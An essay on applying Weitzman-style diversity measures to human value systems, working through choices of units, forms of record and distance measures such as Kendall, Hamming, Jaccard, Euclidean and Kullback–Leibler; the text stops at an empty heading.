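# Measuring diversity among value systems with Weitzman-style distance measures

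## What the measurement is for, and why counting value systems is not enough

Weitzman diversity combines the differences between pairs of objects into a single number for the diversity of the whole collection. The economist Martin Weitzman set out the general method in *On Diversity* (1992) and applied it to the world's crane species a year later. The method can be applied to any collection of objects, given a figure for how different each pair is. The objects could be value systems, and the score could then help compare how much diversity is preserved in two possible long-run futures where different value systems survive.

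A value system is what a person, group or civilization holds to be good or right, and how they prioritize those things. A future is one possible course of history. For measuring diversity, a list of the value systems that somebody still holds at a stated date is enough to describe a future. The list leaves out peace, comfort, population size and most of what makes a future good or bad.

Suppose there are five value systems, each a ranking of liberty (L), welfare (W), tradition (T) and knowledge (K), and a different set of them survives in each of two possible futures.

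| Value system | Ranking, most important first | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | L, W, T, K | survives | survives |
| V2 | L, W, K, T | lost | survives |
| V3 | W, L, T, K | lost | survives |
| V4 | W, L, K, T | lost | survives |
| V5 | K, T, W, L | survives | lost |

V1 and V5 are exact opposites, so the people of Future A disagree about every pair of goods. In Future B, everyone ranks liberty and welfare above tradition and knowledge, and they differ only over the order within each pair.

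### Counting, and two attempts to repair it

Counting value systems ignores how much they differ. A count puts Future B ahead by four to two, but it also treats V1 and V2, which differ only over whether tradition or knowledge comes last, as exactly as diverse a pair as V1 and V5. Work in other fields raises the same objection. *Valuing Diversity* (Livermore, 2024) points out that measures built on types score two species of ant the same as one ant and one primate. *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) argues that twenty varieties of beetle are a less diverse community than a somewhat smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018) gives an example closer to values. Someone who thinks Christianity is closer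 to Judaism than to Sikhism might well call a group of Christians and Jews less diverse than an equally balanced group of Christians and Sikhs, though each group contains two religions.

A count also depends on how someone defines the categories. Stirling notes that "renewable energy" can be one entry in a list of power sources or half a dozen (wind, solar, hydro, tidal and so on). A historian who first lists Protestantism as one entry and then lists its denominations separately raises the count, even though nobody's beliefs have changed.

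One repair is to group similar systems and count the groups. *Diversity*, a survey of the economic literature by the economists Nehring and Puppe, describes a version that Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000. It classes every pair of objects as similar or not, then finds the smallest number of groups into which the set can be divided so that all members of a group are similar to one another. On the five rankings, this method can favour either future or produce a tie, depending on the threshold for similarity, and it includes no rule for setting that threshold. Suppose two rankings are similar when a single swap of neighbouring goods turns one into the other. V1 then goes with V2 and V3 with V4, but V1 and V4 are two swaps apart, so Future B needs two groups. Future A also needs two, so they tie. If two swaps are allowed, all of Future B forms one group and Future A wins by two to one. If none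 are allowed, Future B again wins by four to two.

At the opposite extreme, another repair compares sets only by their two most dissimilar members, a rule that Bervoets and Gravel formalized. Future A now wins outright, but it also ties with a future in which all five systems survive, because V1 and V5 are the most dissimilar pair there too, and V2, V3 and V4 add nothing. Nehring and Puppe object that two maximally different things are not obviously more diverse than many things that differ somewhat less. Weighing the number of items against their dissimilarity requires a distance, not just a ranking of pairs from most to least alike. A distance is a number, zero or greater, that expresses how unlike two items are and is the same in both directions.

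### A property of the set

Diversity is a property of groups, so no value system is diverse by itself. Baum and Owe (2024) write in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* that one cannot sensibly assess the diversity of a frog, but one can assess the diversity of a frog and a human taken together. Stirling finds that people in policy debates constantly praise single options for their diversity, sometimes when they favour those options on other grounds. V5 adds a great deal of diversity to a group in which everyone else holds V1, but very little to a group that already includes a similar system, such as one that ranks knowledge first, tradition second and liberty just ahead of welfare.

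Diversity is also separate from merit. Weitzman (1993) observes in *What to Preserve?* that people who want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity often mean that it is beautiful or majestic. He counts those qualities as direct benefits, which one can add to the value of diversity but should not confuse with it. This separation is less comfortable with value systems, because a cruel one may be very different from the others and would then add a lot to measured diversity.

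Even when the group is settled, "diverse" has more than one meaning. Steel and colleagues ask whether the crowd of about 50,000 at Vancouver's 2017 Vaisakhi festival, a Sikh celebration, was diverse. Someone could say no because nearly everyone belonged to one religion. Someone else could say yes, either because the main Sikh sects of North America were there in proportion to their numbers or because the crowd, unlike Canada as a whole, was mostly not Christian. The "no" depends only on who was in the crowd, while both "yes" answers compare the crowd with an outside population.

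This ambiguity matters when we evaluate futures, because "preserving diversity" could mean keeping the mix of values close to today's. On that reading, a future that kept the present mix unchanged forever would get the highest possible score, even if that mix is lopsided. Weitzman's method instead measures how much the remaining value systems differ from one another.

### Variety, balance and disparity

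Stirling surveyed uses of the word "diversity" from ecology to energy policy, and argues that they all refer to some combination of three properties. He found no obvious candidate for a fourth. Variety is the number of kinds of thing, balance is how evenly the whole is spread across those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from each other. Other things being equal, more of any one property means more diversity, but none is sufficient alone.

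Future B has more variety, and Future A has more disparity. Balance depends on each value system's population share, the fraction of all holders who hold it, which the table leaves out. Suppose 99% of people in Future A hold V1 and 1% hold V5, while in Future B a quarter of people hold each of the four systems. Many people who had leaned towards A would now hesitate. Stirling gives a similar example from electricity supply, in which a country that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources might reasonably seem less diverse than a country that gets its power evenly from three more similar ones.

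Researchers have not settled how to trade these properties off. Stirling doubts that any single index could combine them in a uniquely robust way, and van Dam, in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, still finds no unified framework for measuring them together. But disparity has to come first, because nobody can count kinds, or say how evenly people are spread across them, before judging which differences are big enough to separate one kind from another. For value systems, disparity is surely the hardest of the three to determine.

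### Richness and heterogeneity

Nehring and Puppe find two incompatible intuitions in the literature about how a diversity score should change when a set gains a near-copy of something already in it. On what they call the absolute conception, diversity is richness. It can never fall when the set grows, and a perfect copy leaves it unchanged. On the relative conception, diversity is heterogeneity. Adding more and more near-copies of one object makes the collection almost uniform, so its diversity drops towards the minimum even though every original member is still in it.

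Suppose half of Future A's population holds V1 and half holds V5, and then a large new population arrives holding V2. Richness rises slightly, because V2 is a little different from V1. Heterogeneity may well fall, because two people picked at random are now more likely to agree on nearly everything. Both measurements are accurate, but richness depends on which value systems exist anywhere in the population, while heterogeneity depends on the typical mixture.

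Weitzman's measure is closer to richness measures because it uses only a list of surviving items and the distances between them, and ignores how many individuals each item has. In an earlier working paper, *On the Economics and Analysis of Diversity*, Stirling criticizes the index for not distinguishing a thriving population from a single remaining specimen, and for capturing disparity alone. The first criticism is correct, since a creed with one adherent contributes as much to the score as the same creed with a billion. The second is a little harsh, since the score also rises with every distinct item added to the set.

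Ignoring how many people hold each value system may be less of a problem for questions about preservation than it seems. The wild whooping crane was down to sixteen birds in 1941 and had recovered to about 150 when Weitzman wrote. A measure that discounted the species in 1941 because of its small numbers would have undervalued it. In Weitzman's analysis, small numbers matter because they affect the chance of extinction, which he estimates separately. A creed with one adherent could likewise count in full today and still be unlikely to survive another fifty years. Someone who cares about what it is like to live among people of many convictions needs a measure of heterogeneity instead.

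### Where the question came from

The phrase "preservation of diversity" was already common when Weitzman asked what function its users wanted to optimise. In his paper on cranes, he writes that conservation policy often seems to take place in an analytical vacuum, and that the problem of how best to preserve diversity on a limited budget is "ill defined so long as a value-of-diversity function is not specified." If two plans save different species for the same money and nobody has defined the quantity to be maximised, there is no fact about which plan does better. Weitzman says economists could either abandon such a vague goal or try to give it some structure.

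Weitzman's crane example shows what distances add to a count. There are fifteen crane species, and the experts he consulted led him to give the whooping crane and the Siberian crane the same 35% chance of vanishing from the wild within fifty years. If we only count species, the two losses are equal. But in his table of genetic distances, the whooping crane's nearest relative is 29 units away and the Siberian crane's is 107. If only one of the fifteen species disappeared, losing the Siberian crane would therefore reduce diversity much more than losing the whooping crane.

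This rests on a premise that Weitzman states openly: if we cannot say how dissimilar two objects are, it is hard to see how we could say how diverse many objects are. The premise seems right, but it shifts the difficulty to judging dissimilarity. Nehring and Puppe add that the approach is fruitful only to the extent that our intuitions about similarity are easier to get at than our intuitions about diversity. For birds they probably are, thanks to DNA, though Weitzman admits to using genetic distance mainly because somebody had measured it. For values it is much less clear. Deciding whether a Stoic is further from a Confucian than from a utilitarian may be no easier than deciding which of two civilizations is more diverse.

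### How far the idea has got

Nobody appears to have published a Weitzman score for a set of value systems, cultures or civilizations, but separate works address parts of the problem. Livermore proposes using the index to compare whole worlds, though by the variety of experiences in them rather than by their value systems, and names the lack of a suitable distance measure as the main challenge. Forethought's *The Saturation View*, a draft on a related problem, likewise compares a world of extraordinarily varied lives with a homogeneous one. *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) treats culture as a bundle of norms, attitudes and preferences and measures it with surveys of individual values, which are close to the data a distance measure would need. Baum and Owe discuss moral diversity, the spread of moral views across a population, and report that to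 their knowledge nobody had yet considered whether it is valuable in itself.

To produce the missing number, researchers would first have to decide what counts as one value system and describe each system in a form that allows comparison. They would then need a measure of the distance between systems, tested on cases where the right answer is fairly clear. Weitzman's recursion, which computes a set's diversity score from the scores of its subsets, would use those distances to score each future. Repeating the calculation with other formulas would show how much the ranking of futures depends on the recursion. Because nobody knows which value systems will survive, the comparison has to cover many possible sets of survivors, weighted by their probabilities. Someone would still have to judge whether a higher score makes a future better.

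## Choosing the units and recording each value system

Anyone listing the value systems in a future must first decide whose values to list. The same population could be listed as eight billion persons, a few hundred religious and philosophical traditions, about two hundred states or a handful of civilizations, and each list can give a different diversity score. Biologists face the same choice. Weitzman notes that one could measure diversity among individual animals, species, communities or ecosystems, and his crane paper leaves open "the difficult issue of which conservation unit is the most appropriate." He worked with species and expected many of the same themes to apply at other levels, but had not worked out a numerical example for any of those levels.

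### One world, two scores

Livermore gives an example in which the choice of level determines the result. Abe, Betty and Caleb each live through three periods and have one of three experiences, X, Y or Z, in each period.

| Person | Left World | Right World |
|---|---|---|
| Abe | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| Betty | X, Y, Y | X, Y, Z |
| Caleb | X, Z, Z | X, Y, Z |

Left World and Right World each contain three Xs, three Ys and three Zs. If the items are experiences, and any two different experiences are one unit apart, both worlds score 2, because Y adds one unit to X, Z adds another, and the six repeats add nothing. If the items are whole lives, Right World scores zero because its three lives are the same, while Left World scores more than zero. Livermore adds that Abe, Betty and Caleb could just as well be towns.

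The choice of unit also affects diversity scores for value systems. Suppose two countries are the same size. In one future, half the people in each country hold V1 and the other half hold its exact reverse, V5. In another, everyone in the first country holds V1 and everyone in the second holds V5. If the units are the value systems people hold, both futures contain V1 and V5 and get the same score. If the units are countries, the first future scores zero because the two countries are alike, and the second gets the highest score possible for two rankings.

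People in the first future disagree with their neighbours, while people in the second disagree with foreigners. Neither list is wrong, so whoever measures diversity has to decide which kind of disagreement they want to preserve before calculating anything.

### Persons, traditions, states and civilizations

Livermore prefers lives to single experiences because it may be impossible to isolate an indivisible experience, whereas each life has a clear boundary. A similar argument favours persons over single opinions. We learn little from a person's opinion that liberty matters until we know what that person would give up for it. Using persons also avoids sorting people into groups. Livermore says that people do not fit neatly into groups, and sorting them has often done them profound harm. Hashemi and Endriss use persons as units in *Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group*, where each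 voter is one item and the voter's ranking of the alternatives is the record.

Hardly anyone alive today will still be alive in 2200, so the unit that survives has to be the ranking rather than the person who currently holds it.

Traditions such as Stoicism or Catholicism outlast their members, and many have written texts that a researcher can consult. *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) also defends treating values as a property of groups. Psychologists rarely speak of a group's attitudes, but societies and political parties have shared norms about what people ought to do. Still, a shared name is weak evidence of shared values. In a study of 76 countries, Desmet and colleagues found that ethnic identity helps predict a person's values, but that values vary more within ethnic groups than between them. People who join a creed because they agree with it should have more similar values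 than members of an ethnic group, though probably less similar than the creed's texts suggest.

Countries are convenient units because so much of the data is reported by country. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, set two conditions for using countries as stand-ins for cultures: values must vary little within each country and a lot between countries. They grant that this is reasonable to expect. Schools, media and political institutions mostly stop at the border, and travel was expensive for most of history. But colonial powers drew many borders for their own convenience (Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies), and a company's mailroom staff may have different values from its executives.

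To test the two conditions, Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that used the psychologist Geert Hofstede's four dimensions of cultural values, which include individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. About 80% of the variation lay within countries. That figure is uncertain because two biases affect it in opposite directions. Each data point is the average of a survey sample, which hides disagreement within the sample and lowers the within-country share, while differences in how researchers recruited their samples raise it. But the broad result is consistent with *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011), which reports more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries in three data sets, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. A score computed from national averages would therefore miss most of the variation in what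 people value.

Whole civilizations make sense as units for the very long run, when settlements may have little contact with one another. Livermore imagines a society that sends out many space colonies of about a million people, all descended from identical sets of embryos, and assumes that the colonies stay extremely similar. Diversity measured across the colonies would then be close to zero, even though people within each colony could disagree a great deal.

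Dividing countries into smaller regions does not solve the problem either. Taras and colleagues point out that smaller regions are more uniform internally but also more similar to one another, so the second condition fails. They recommend looking for fewer populations, each homogeneous and clearly different from the rest, wherever their members live, and suggest that professions and social classes may be better units than nations. This seems the right approach for preserving value systems. The items are then the distinct value systems, which can be found by studying persons, traditions and states.

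### Duplicates, splitting and lumping

If a second community adopts V1 word for word, the number of communities goes up by one, but Weitzman's score does not change, because the new item is at distance zero from one already in the set. Weitzman makes the same point about wildlife, writing that if several populations are absolutely identical, losing one does not reduce diversity.

Some other distance-based formulas handle copies badly. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, propose that replacing a duplicate with a new item should always increase a collection's diversity. The average distance between pairs, a very common measure, violates this rule. For sixteen points in a unit square, the average is highest, at 0.91, with four copies at each corner, and only 0.71 in an arrangement that spreads the points across the square. Weitzman's recursion satisfies the rule, since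 a copy adds nothing and a new item adds at least its distance to the nearest existing one.

That protection covers only exact copies. Suppose a tradition splits into 101 sects, each at least 0.1 units from every other. The hundred extra sects add at least 10 units, more than a completely foreign tradition 6 units away would add. Using people as units makes this worse, because survey error alone will make almost everyone look slightly different from everyone else, and billions of tiny distances could outweigh the large ones.

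A coarse record limits how much measured diversity can grow as people are added. Four goods can be ranked in only 24 ways without ties, so once all 24 rankings are present, every further person duplicates an existing ranking and adds no diversity. With ten goods there are 3,628,800 rankings, so the limit hardly matters.

Lumping causes the opposite error. If a historian files all four systems of Future B under "liberal", that future becomes a set with one member and scores zero.

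Merging duplicates means ignoring how many people hold each view, a property that Hashemi and Endriss call support-invariance. They prove that a support-invariant measure must rank groups only by their number of distinct views if it meets two further conditions. The first is that it ranks unanimity below any disagreement. The second is that when two groups both gain the same new view, the measure never changes which group is more diverse. Weitzman's score is support-invariant and meets the first condition, so it can differ from a plain count only by violating the second. Violating it is desirable here, because what V5 adds should depend on which systems are already there.

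### Which values to record

People do not always live by the values they profess. *Values Theory and Research* asks whether someone who claims to believe in protecting the environment will reliably recycle or support environmental laws, and reports that some scholars doubt values predict behaviour at all. Gaballo and Savaglio (2013) start from behaviour, arguing that a society's diversity depends on what its members freely choose, not just on how many options they have. In their model, everyone faces the same options and chooses the one they like best.

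That method gives an unstable record of the five rankings. When offered all four goods, holders of V1 and V2 both choose liberty and look identical. When offered only tradition and knowledge, V1's holders choose tradition and V2's choose knowledge. A government could therefore change the measured diversity of enacted values by removing options, without changing anybody's convictions. Convictions are probably better to record for long-run comparisons, although a creed that nobody has acted on for generations may be only words that people repeat.

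Questionnaires can also mix up what people value with what they think they are supposed to value. If everyone gives the expected answer in public, a varied population will look uniform. *What Kinds of Value Motives* separates personal values from expected ones by asking 1,456 people in eight countries what they value themselves and what their society expects them to value.

BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* reports that nations differ mostly in values, while organizations differ mostly in practices such as symbols and rituals. A researcher who chose companies as the units and recorded their rituals might therefore find a lot of diversity that has little to do with values.

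Another choice is whether to record final values, which people hold as ends, or instrumental values, which they hold as means. One person may defend free speech for its own sake and another because it helps science. They vote the same way today, but they would disagree if censorship turned out to help science more. Two utilitarians who disagree about rent control may differ only in their beliefs about economics. Recording final values, with factual beliefs in a separate column, shows that the first pair differ in their values and that the second pair may not. This is harder, because many people have never worked out which of their values are final.

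Some value systems survive only in books. Weitzman's extinction probabilities for cranes refer to extinction in the wild, even though the birds can breed in captivity. In a later paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019), he treats each species as a library, and a dead creed with surviving scriptures is close to a literal one. Baum and Owe give some reason to care about such remains. They imagine that the universe is about to be destroyed and only one capsule will survive. They would rather fill it with a cup, a ball and a shoe than with three cups, although nobody will ever see the objects. They concede that this preference may depend on the objects' connection to human civilization.

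A person who shares that intuition could keep a second list for archived systems and score it separately. If archived systems were on the main list, a future in which people hold only one value system and the rest survive in archives would look as diverse as a future in which people still hold them all.

### Forms of record

Every system on the list needs the same form of record so that the systems can be compared. The table shows five forms, with invented entries for someone who holds V1.

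| Form | Example for V1 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | liberty, welfare, tradition, knowledge | how much more one good matters than the next |
| Profile of weights | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | conditions, and limits that no trade-off can override |
| Yes/no answers | "Does liberty come before welfare?" Yes | strength of conviction, and anything the questions miss |
| Distribution over answers | 90% yes, 10% no | which answers go together, if each question has its own tally |
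| Function scoring outcomes | a number for every possible state of society | reasons, and duties that do not depend on outcomes |

A ranking is the easiest to collect, but V1's entry is the same whether its holder thinks liberty is slightly more important than welfare or a thousand times more important. Weights record the size of that difference, but they cannot express "liberty first, except in wartime", or a refusal to trade away any liberty at all. Weights also introduce differences of degree. Baum and Owe observe that people who value diversity usually have types in mind, such as kinds of animal, and that their intuitions may not extend to differences in amount. It is doubtful whether someone who gives liberty a weight of 45% instead of 40% adds to diversity, while someone who values a good that nobody else recognizes much more clearly does.

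Yes/no answers can record everything in a ranking, since six questions of the form "does this good come before that one?" determine the order of four goods. They can also record views that a ranking of goods leaves out, such as whether it is ever right to lie. Ammann et al. describe preferences by features such as having a given alternative at the top, and each feature amounts to a yes/no question. But whoever writes the questions decides which disagreements can appear.

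A distribution suits a person who is unsure or a group whose members disagree. Livermore similarly proposes treating a life as a distribution over the experiences in it. However, tallying each question separately loses a lot of information about which answers occur together. If half a group holds V1 and half holds V5, all six questions split evenly. They also split evenly in a group divided equally between V2 and its reverse, though the two groups have no ranking in common. A researcher can keep this information by recording how many people give each complete set of answers.

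A function scoring outcomes can describe conditions and trade-offs in full detail, but nobody could write one out for a real tradition. Two functions may express the same priorities and differ only in their units, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, so any distance between them must not depend on the choice of scale. Promises are also hard to represent unless the description of an outcome includes how it came about.

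### A working procedure

1. Say what kind of disagreement the comparison is about: between persons, between communities or between civilizations.
2. Look for distinct value systems at that level, and split any group whose members plainly hold different ones.
3. Choose one form of record, and apply the same rule to every system on whether to record professed or enacted values, final or instrumental ones.
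4. Merge identical records, and put systems without living holders on a separate list.
5. Repeat the comparison with broader units and with narrower ones.

If the last step reverses the order of two futures, their ranking depends as much on the choice of units as on the futures, and the report should give both rankings.

The fixation index, which VoxEU's *Breakdowns of social consensus* borrows from population genetics, divides the variation between groups by the total variation. For the two countries described earlier, the index is 0 when both are split between V1 and V5, and 1 when each is unanimous. A value near 0 is a warning that knowing a person's group barely helps predict their values. A high value is less informative, since treating every person as a separate group always gives 1.

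Another bad sign is a record that matches nobody's values. In a country split evenly between V1 and V5, each of the four goods has an average position of 2.5, so the national average ranks all four equally, although no citizen does.

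## Defining a distance between two value systems

Once every value system is recorded in the same form, a formula can assign a number to any pair of records. Mathematicians usually add two conditions to the definition of a distance: an item is at distance zero from itself, and a detour through a third item is never shorter than the direct route. The second condition is called the triangle inequality, and Weitzman's recursion works without it. A distance that meets all these conditions is a pseudometric, or a metric if only identical items are at distance zero. A pseudometric often suits value systems better, because two different records can express the same values.

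### Rankings

The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of goods that they place in opposite orders. V1 (L, W, T, K) and V4 (W, L, K, T) both rank liberty and welfare above tradition and knowledge. They differ only in the order of liberty and welfare and the order of tradition and knowledge, so the distance between them is 2. The distance also equals the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring goods needed to turn one ranking into the other. The five systems have ten distances, one for each pair of systems.

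| | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| V2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| V3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| V4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| V5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Four goods make six pairs, so the largest possible distance is 6. V5 is closer to V4 than to the others because both put welfare above liberty and knowledge above tradition.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar distance called discordance, which is the share of comparisons on which two value systems disagree. V1 and V4 would score 2/6, or 0.33. The paper's comparisons are between concrete options, such as train journeys, instead of abstract goods, so the discordance depends on which options people face. If none of the options trades tradition against knowledge, V1 and V2 have a discordance of zero.

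Their formula also counts a tie in one ranking against a preference in the other as a full disagreement. For example, someone who ranks liberty and welfare equal first, then tradition, then knowledge is one unit from both V1 and V3, although V1 and V3 are only one unit apart. Counting a tie against a preference as half a disagreement would put this person midway between them, which seems more natural.

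The main weakness of the Kendall distance is that it counts every pair equally. V1 is as far from V2, which differs only in what comes last, as from V3, which puts a different good first. Ammann and Puppe (2025), in *Preference diversity*, list other features by which rankings can differ, and several of them suggest a distance. One such distance compares only the top goods, which makes V1 and V2 identical and V3 different from both. But it ignores every difference below first place. If a group ranks three options abc, acb and cab, a newcomer who ranks them cba brings no new favourite but is the first to put b above a. A compromise is to add up how many places each good moves. V1 and V2 are then 2 apart and V1 and V5 are 8 apart, a ratio of four to one instead of six to one. This still treats the top and bottom of the list alike. Making first place matter more requires choosing weights, and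 the rankings don't determine how large those should be.

The distances also depend on the list of goods. If a researcher divides liberty into freedom of speech and freedom of trade, and everyone keeps the two side by side in the same order, the distance from V1 to V3 doubles to 2 while the distance from V1 to V2 stays at 1, even though nobody's views have changed.

People can also use the same word for different values. Two people who both rank liberty first are at distance zero even if one means freedom from interference and the other means having the resources to live as one chooses. They may vote in opposite ways on every tax. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a society agrees on how well each option serves each value. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) makes each agent's interpretation of the options part of that agent's value system, alongside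 the weights. This is a better model for traditions that developed separately, but it requires a much longer record.

### Yes/no answers

The Hamming distance is the number of questions on which two records differ. On the six questions of the form "does this good come before that one?", it equals the Kendall distance. Each disagreement on a question beyond the ranking adds 1. If holders of V1 and V2 also disagree about whether lying is ever right and whether animals have rights, the distance rises from 1 to 3.

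The Hamming distance can count one disagreement twice. Consider three statements: the state may tax the rich to help the poor, the state may ban dangerous drugs, and the state may do both. One person accepts all three. Another accepts the tax but rejects the ban, and so has to reject the third statement too. The Hamming distance between them is 2, although both differences come from their disagreement about the ban. In *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, Duddy and Piggins (2012) argue that the distance in an example of this form should be 1, and they give a set of axioms that a different distance uniquely satisfies.

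Two logically consistent sets of answers are directly linked if no third consistent set keeps all the answers they share. The distance between any two sets is the smallest number of links on a path from one to the other. The two people above both accept the tax, and no other consistent set does, so they are one link apart. Someone who rejects all three statements is two links from someone who accepts all three, although their Hamming distance is 3.

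The judgments in a ranking are also logically connected, since anyone who puts liberty above welfare and welfare above tradition must put liberty above tradition. But the correction changes none of the ten distances in the table. One strict ranking can always be turned into another by swapping neighbours that the two order differently, and every ranking along the way keeps all the pairs on which they agree. Each link between rankings is therefore a single swap, and counting the links gives the Kendall distance again.

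The correction removes only strict implications. A questionnaire with ten questions about religion will usually put a believer and an atheist about ten units apart, even though no answer logically implies the others. Merging questions whose answers are strongly correlated would help, but someone has to decide how strong the correlation must be.

Hamming distance can also mislead when the answers record which commitments a creed contains. Two creeds with three commitments each, none of them shared, are at distance 6. Two creeds with fifty commitments each, 46 of them shared, are at distance 8, so they count as further apart even though they agree on almost everything. The Jaccard distance divides the number of unshared commitments by the number that appear in either creed, which gives 1 for the short creeds and about 0.15 for the long ones. Marchant and Sarkar (2025), in *Axiomatic characterizations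 of dissimilarity orderings and distances between sets*, work out axioms for both distances and two others, so a researcher can choose a distance by the principles it satisfies. Jaccard seems the safer choice for creeds of very different lengths, although adding the same platitudes to two creeds would reduce the distance between them.

### Profiles of weights

For weights, the usual choice is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each good. Suppose each of the five systems gives 40% to its first good, then 30%, 20% and 10% to the rest. V1 and V5 differ by 30, 10, 10 and 30 points, so the distance between them is the square root of 2,000, or about 44.7. V1 and V2 differ by 10 points on each of two goods, so the distance between them is about 14.1.

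A complete reversal is therefore only 3.2 times as large as a single swap, compared with six times on the Kendall distance. In a score that adds distances together, three differences the size of a single swap add up to 42, almost as much as a complete reversal, whereas on the Kendall distance they add up to only half of a complete reversal.

Because weights record intensity, the Euclidean distance between them can also contradict the Kendall distance. One person might give the four goods 28, 26, 24 and 22%, and another might give them 22, 24, 26 and 28%. Their rankings are exact opposites, but both care about everything nearly equally, and their Euclidean distance is only 8.9. Someone who puts 97% on liberty and divides the rest as 1.5, 1 and 0.5% has the same ranking as V1 but is 67 units away from it. By this measure, that person is further from V1 than V5 is, which is right only if intensity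 matters more than direction. I expect most people would say direction matters more, at least when the two sides have to settle which good gives way.

Squaring also gives extra weight to large disagreements. A three-step gap on one survey question counts as much as nine one-step gaps, but only as much as three if the differences are not squared.

The typical error with weights is to compare the raw numbers. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the order of preference among outcomes unchanged. Weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 therefore express the same priorities as 4, 3, 2 and 1, but the raw Euclidean distance between the two records is 49.3, which is more than the distance between V1 and its exact opposite. Rescaling each record first so that its weights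 add up to 100% removes the error.

Another option is to rescale each record to the same geometric length, which changes the relative distances. When weights add up to 100%, the distance from a person who cares only about liberty to one who cares equally about all four goods is 61% of the distance to one who cares only about welfare. When the records have equal length, the figure is 71%.

The same formula works for graded survey answers. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the Euclidean distance between two sets of answers by the largest distance the questionnaire allows, so the result falls between 0 and 1.

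### Distributions over answers

Livermore suggests the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence for comparing lives, and the same formula can compare groups whose members give different answers. The ordinary divergence from P to Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p and q are the shares of P and Q that give a particular answer, and the sum runs over all the answers. It is a measure of how poorly Q predicts answers drawn from P. Livermore describes it as the mutual information between two distributions, but that is a different quantity, and a larger divergence means that the distributions are less alike.

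Suppose 90% of group A say that liberty comes before welfare, while group C is evenly split. The divergence from A to C is 0.37, but from C to A it is 0.51. Weitzman's method requires the same distance in both directions, so the symmetrised version adds the two divergences to get 0.88.

If only 10% of group B say yes, the symmetrised divergence between A and B is 3.52, but the divergences from A to C and from C to B add up to only 1.76. This breaks the triangle inequality, so the divergence is not a pseudometric. Weitzman's recursion can still be applied to it, but extremes will count for much more than a reader used to ordinary distances would expect.

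Zeros are the more serious problem. If nobody in B says yes, the divergence from A to B includes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0), which is infinite. A single dissenter can be enough to cause this. If all 100 people in one village put liberty first, and 99 of 100 do in another, the divergence from the unanimous village to the divided one is only 0.01. The divergence in the opposite direction is infinite, because the dissenter's answer has a share of 1% in the divided village and zero in the unanimous one.

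The five systems are all cases of this kind. If we treat each as a distribution over the 24 possible rankings, with all its weight on one ranking, any two different systems are infinitely far apart. Every set of two or more would have infinite diversity, so we could not compare Future A with Future B.

A common fix is to give every answer a small minimum share, but the size of that minimum then largely determines the result. The symmetrised divergence between A and a group in which almost nobody says yes is 6.0 if the share saying yes is 1%, 10.3 if it is one in ten thousand, and 14.4 if it is one in a million, although no survey could distinguish the last two shares.

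The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and then averages the results, is never infinite. On a scale where complete disagreement is 1, the two villages are 0.005 apart. But the divergence is 1 for any two distributions with no answer in common, so V1 would be as far from V2 as from V5. Like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it does not depend on how similar the answers are to one another.

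A transport distance measures how far people would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, with the Kendall distance as the length of each move. If everyone in one group holds V1 and the other group is split evenly between V1 and V2, half the people have to move one unit, so the distance is 0.5. If the second group is split evenly between V1 and V5 instead, half have to move six units, so the distance is 3. For two unanimous groups, the transport distance is the Kendall distance between their rankings. The transport distance seems clearly better than Livermore's suggestion for comparing value systems, provided that a distance between the individual answers is available.

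### Functions that score outcomes

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many different functions can represent the same value system. Euclidean distance can treat these functions as far apart even when they differ only in their units. For example, the distance between scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and scores of 400, 300, 200 and 100 is 542. Yet scores of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 are only 0.11 away from their negatives, which recommend the opposite choices. A sensible distance measure must first remove differences that don't affect any choice.

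Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score, have studied this problem in detail. Their reward functions assign a reward to each step from one state of the world to the next. Some differences between such functions are easy to spot. *Poolwise* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores answers to questions, where adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a given question leaves their ranking unchanged.

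Potential shaping is harder to recognize. It adds a credit for reaching certain states and takes the credit back on leaving them or as time passes in them. For example, suppose two value systems judge a country's progress towards universal literacy, and both give each year's score 10% less weight than the previous year's.

- The first gives 10 points in the year the country reaches its goal and nothing otherwise.
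- The second gives 4.5 points for getting halfway, deducts 0.5 for every further year spent halfway, deducts 5 for slipping back to the start, and gives 5 for getting from halfway to the goal.

The two systems always lead to the same choices, even though the second appears to value partial progress, because they give the same total for every route from the start. A country that gets halfway in one year and finishes in the next earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the first system and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the second. A country that stays halfway forever earns nothing under the first system. Under the second, it earns 4.5 points, followed by deductions worth 4.5.

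#### EPIC

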